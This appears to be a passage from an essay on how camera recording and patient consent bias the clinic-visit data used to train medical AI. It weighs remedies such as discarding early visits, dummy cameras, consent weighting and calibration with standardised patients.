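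The depression results are less convincing than they look. One classifier scored 0.67 on silence and 0.66 on full recordings, but 76% of the people in that collection were not depressed, and a program that called everybody healthy would score about 0.66. The classifier may have learned very little from either. Scores were also much lower on silence than on speech in one of the two Parkinson's collections (0.52 against 0.87 on the same measure). The danger for clinic recordings is still real, because if most patients with memory problems attend one clinic with a noisy fan, a system could learn to detect the fan instead of the memory problems.

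Emotion recognition has a related problem because much of its training material is posed. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 761 images from two popular collections of supposedly natural faces and judged 41% of them to be posed. Their method was rough, since it counted a person looking straight at the camera in bright artificial light as posing. Still, the mix of posed and natural faces matters because other researchers have found that emotion recognition works less well on spontaneous expressions.

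Recorded visits would show more natural faces than stock photographs do, but a patient who smiles politely on camera while receiving bad news would still be hard to interpret. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* makes a similar point about voices. A vocal feature that is associated with depression when people read a set text aloud may not mean the same thing in ordinary conversation. A developer would need to test a system under the conditions in which doctors will use it.

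### Is better-than-usual care a better teacher?

Doctors often examine patients more thoroughly when they are observed. A developer might welcome this reactivity in the training data if the AI is meant to give good care, rather than copy the care an average doctor gives when tired.

Research on imitation learning gives this view some support. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites work in which removing the worst demonstrations significantly improved what a robot learned, and evidence that adding variety does not always help if quality is poor. If filming discourages careless examinations, it might improve the data in the same way.

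But filming does not reliably encourage better care, because what looks good to an audience may differ from what the patient needs. De Masi and colleagues suggest that clinicians might avoid unconventional but appropriate decisions, or favour actions that are easy to document. Clinics may also be unable to sustain the extra care. An assistant that has learned from doctors who take an additional minute per visit could keep recommending steps that an ordinary clinic has no time for.

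The argument also concerns only the doctor. If patients are guarded, an AI trained on these visits will get few examples of how to respond to someone who has just admitted to drinking a bottle of wine a night.

If the aim is excellent care, developers can pursue it more directly by asking experts to grade the recordings and training on the best, whatever made them good. They can also write down what good care requires. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue for training AI on explicit principles, partly because people are better at stating sensible rules than at following them. Written principles work well for instructions like "check which medicines the patient takes", but less well for the tacit skills that attracted researchers to video.

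Systems can also improve through practice, without imitating anyone. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a medical AI on simulated patients and rewarded it for good consultations. Its average clinical score rose from 3.93 to 4.43 and its naturalness score from 2.52 to 3.24. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 32 psychiatrists played patients to test an interviewing system trained in simulation. Evaluators found invented clinical details in one of its 60 interviews and in five of the untrained version's 60, though the difference could be due to chance.

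In some simple tasks, learners outperform the best demonstrations they receive, as *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) found with a program that balances a pole on a cart. A system that learns from usual care is therefore not necessarily limited to that standard. However, a simulated patient hides heavy drinking only as often as its designers decide. Clinicians judged 99 of 100 simulated encounters in *ResidencyRL* to be realistic, but an encounter can seem realistic even if simulated patients are far too honest on average. Designers still need good evidence about how real patients behave, so the problem of estimation remains.

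### Does it matter if the finished system also listens?

Another defence of recorded data is that patients will also know about the finished system. On this view, if patients will be guarded around an AI scribe, it should be trained on guarded behaviour rather than on how patients behave when unrecorded.

According to *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019), when taking part in a study changes the outcome, the results apply to a setting where everyone undergoes the study's procedures. Similarly, recordings would show what happens when clinics record every visit in the same way. An AI scribe may work in a setting close to that one.

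The robot experiments also suggest that matching the conditions of use can matter more than having perfectly accurate data. After training on 100 demonstrations, 75 of them with altered joint readings, the robot completed the precise part of the task in 67% of trials, about as often as after training on accurate data alone. Success fell to 27% when more altered demonstrations replaced the 25 accurate ones. When the robot's own joints did not match the training data, it failed in all 30 trials. A scribe's developer might therefore benefit from including some visits recorded under the exact conditions in which clinics will use the product.

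Even if the visits where the AI is used are also recorded, they may not be recorded in the same way as the visits it was trained on. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) explains that the results of two trials should agree if their patients are comparable and taking part has the same effect in both. A research visit with a camera on the patient's forehead, a coordinator and a gift card differs in many ways from a routine visit with a phone on the desk. Patients may also become more relaxed about scribes over the years, or more suspicious after a well-publicised leak.

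Matching also does not correct for consent selection. Some patients who refuse to let a company train AI on their visit will accept a scribe that deletes the audio, so the scribe will be used with patients who are missing from its training data.

The argument also does not apply to systems that do not process conversations. A program that uses appointment records to advise a health service on alcohol treatment needs an accurate estimate of how many people drink heavily, including those who would never say so on camera. For a system that does process conversations, a better solution is to link patients' answers to later evidence. If blood tests and later diagnoses show how often patients who say they drink "now and then" actually drink heavily, the system can learn to treat that answer with caution. Guarded recordings would then be useful because they contain the same evasions that the system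 will encounter.

### What each remedy can fix

No single remedy deals with doctors' reactivity, patients' reactivity and consent selection.

| Remedy | Doctors' reactivity | Patients' reactivity | Consent selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping early visits | The part that fades | Very little | No |
| Long familiarisation | The part that fades | Only in frequent visitors | No |
| Dummy cameras | Partly | Only with deception | No |
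| Weighting by likelihood of consent | No | No | The part that known characteristics explain |
| Calibration with standardised patients | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Comparison with unrecorded visits' records | If it changes what the record contains | Very little | Partly |

Dropping each doctor's early visits is simple but loses a lot of data. If the Observer team discarded the first ten recordings of every clinician, to match the lower end of Leonard and Masatu's estimate, only 25 of its first 100 visits would remain, from five clinicians, with 11 from one of them. Discarding the first few minutes of every visit instead would remove many glances at the camera, but patients often use those minutes to explain why they have come.

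A long familiarisation period keeps more of the data. A clinic could leave the equipment running for months before saving any recordings. This should help doctors get used to it, but a patient who comes twice a year would need five years or more to reach ten visits, and might still worry about who will watch the recordings.

A dummy camera, which stands in the room without recording, could get doctors used to the equipment without creating private footage. Doctors could agree in advance not to be told which days are recorded. For a dummy to affect patients as a real camera does, however, staff would have to deceive them, because patients who know the camera is off have less to react to. Dummies can also hide reactivity instead of removing it, because a doctor who is on her best behaviour whenever she sees a camera will act the same whether or not it is recording.

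Weighting addresses consent selection by giving more weight to recordings of the kinds of patients who agree less often. If patients like the one in a recording agree half the time, that recording counts twice. In the worked example, perfect weights would raise the estimate from 13.2% to 16.8%. The remaining gap is due to the camera's effect on the people who agreed, which weighting cannot correct.

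Real weights would do worse, because nobody knows which refused visits would have contained a disclosure. Suppose only half of the 200 sensitive visits appear in the appointment book under a revealing reason, such as "anxiety", and the rest appear as backache or a check-up. Weighting by the stated reason would then bring the estimate only to 14.8%. Rose (2023) likewise warns in *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* that methods for handling gaps in health data have limited power when the reasons for the gaps are related to what is missing.

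Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, tested how well weighting predicts a medical model's performance on people outside its training data. They simulated selective participation using records from a large and diverse American health database. When only some of the causes of participation were available, ordinary weighting overestimated the model's performance in 18% of these tests and in 71% of tests on fully artificial data. Their own method, which gives a pessimistic estimate, overestimated performance in only 3% of the tests on health records and 10% of those on artificial data.

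A developer of an AI trained on recorded visits could use the method to warn of poor performance, but Liu and colleagues tested it mainly on simple categories such as diagnoses, and not on video. The method also assumes that selection affects only who enters the data, whereas filming can also change what the data contain.

A developer cannot check the weights using the recordings alone. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that selected data cannot by themselves confirm assumptions about how they were selected, and recommends starting from a random sample with known chances of selection. A complete random sample of recordings is impossible when consent is required, because some patients will refuse. But staff could choose visits at random and ask patients who refuse recording for something less intrusive, such as ticking the topics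 they discussed on an anonymous list. Brito's log of reasons for refusal is a start, though an entry such as "private" gives little information.

Developers can also report a range for the share of visits that contain a disclosure. In the worked example, they would see 113 disclosures and know that 146 of the 1,000 visits were missing. The share would be 11% if none of the missing visits contained a disclosure and 26% if all of them did. This range includes the true figure no matter who refuses, although it ignores suppressed disclosures. With Observer's consent rate of 61%, the range would be 39 percentage points wide and of little practical use.

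Calibration with standardised patients measures how the camera changes doctors' behaviour. An actor could present the same symptoms to the same doctors with and without a camera, after the doctors had agreed in general to such visits. If the doctors asked about alcohol in 70% of the filmed visits and 55% of the others, a developer could lower an estimate based on real recordings to match. This would not measure the camera's effect on patients, because the actors follow a script whether or not anyone is filming. The correction would also apply only to averages. Knowing that doctors ask less often off camera does not show which of the filmed questions to delete, so the recordings themselves would still differ from usual care.

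Comparing filmed visits with the medical records of unfilmed ones is cheaper because those records already exist. The comparison can show whether patients with depression are missing from the recordings or whether doctors order more tests on camera, but it requires permission to use the records and is limited to what clinicians write down.

The comparison would be much stronger if a clinic asked everyone for consent and then recorded a random half of those who agreed. Among those patients, the difference between recorded and unrecorded visits would measure reactivity. The difference between the unrecorded half and all patients, including those who refused, would measure consent selection. Staff would have to tell patients which group they were in, or the unrecorded half might still behave as if they were being filmed. The project would give up half its possible recordings, and it could measure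 only what appears in the records or in a short questionnaire. But it would estimate both terms in the equation separately, which neither Observer nor the Mayo project can now do.
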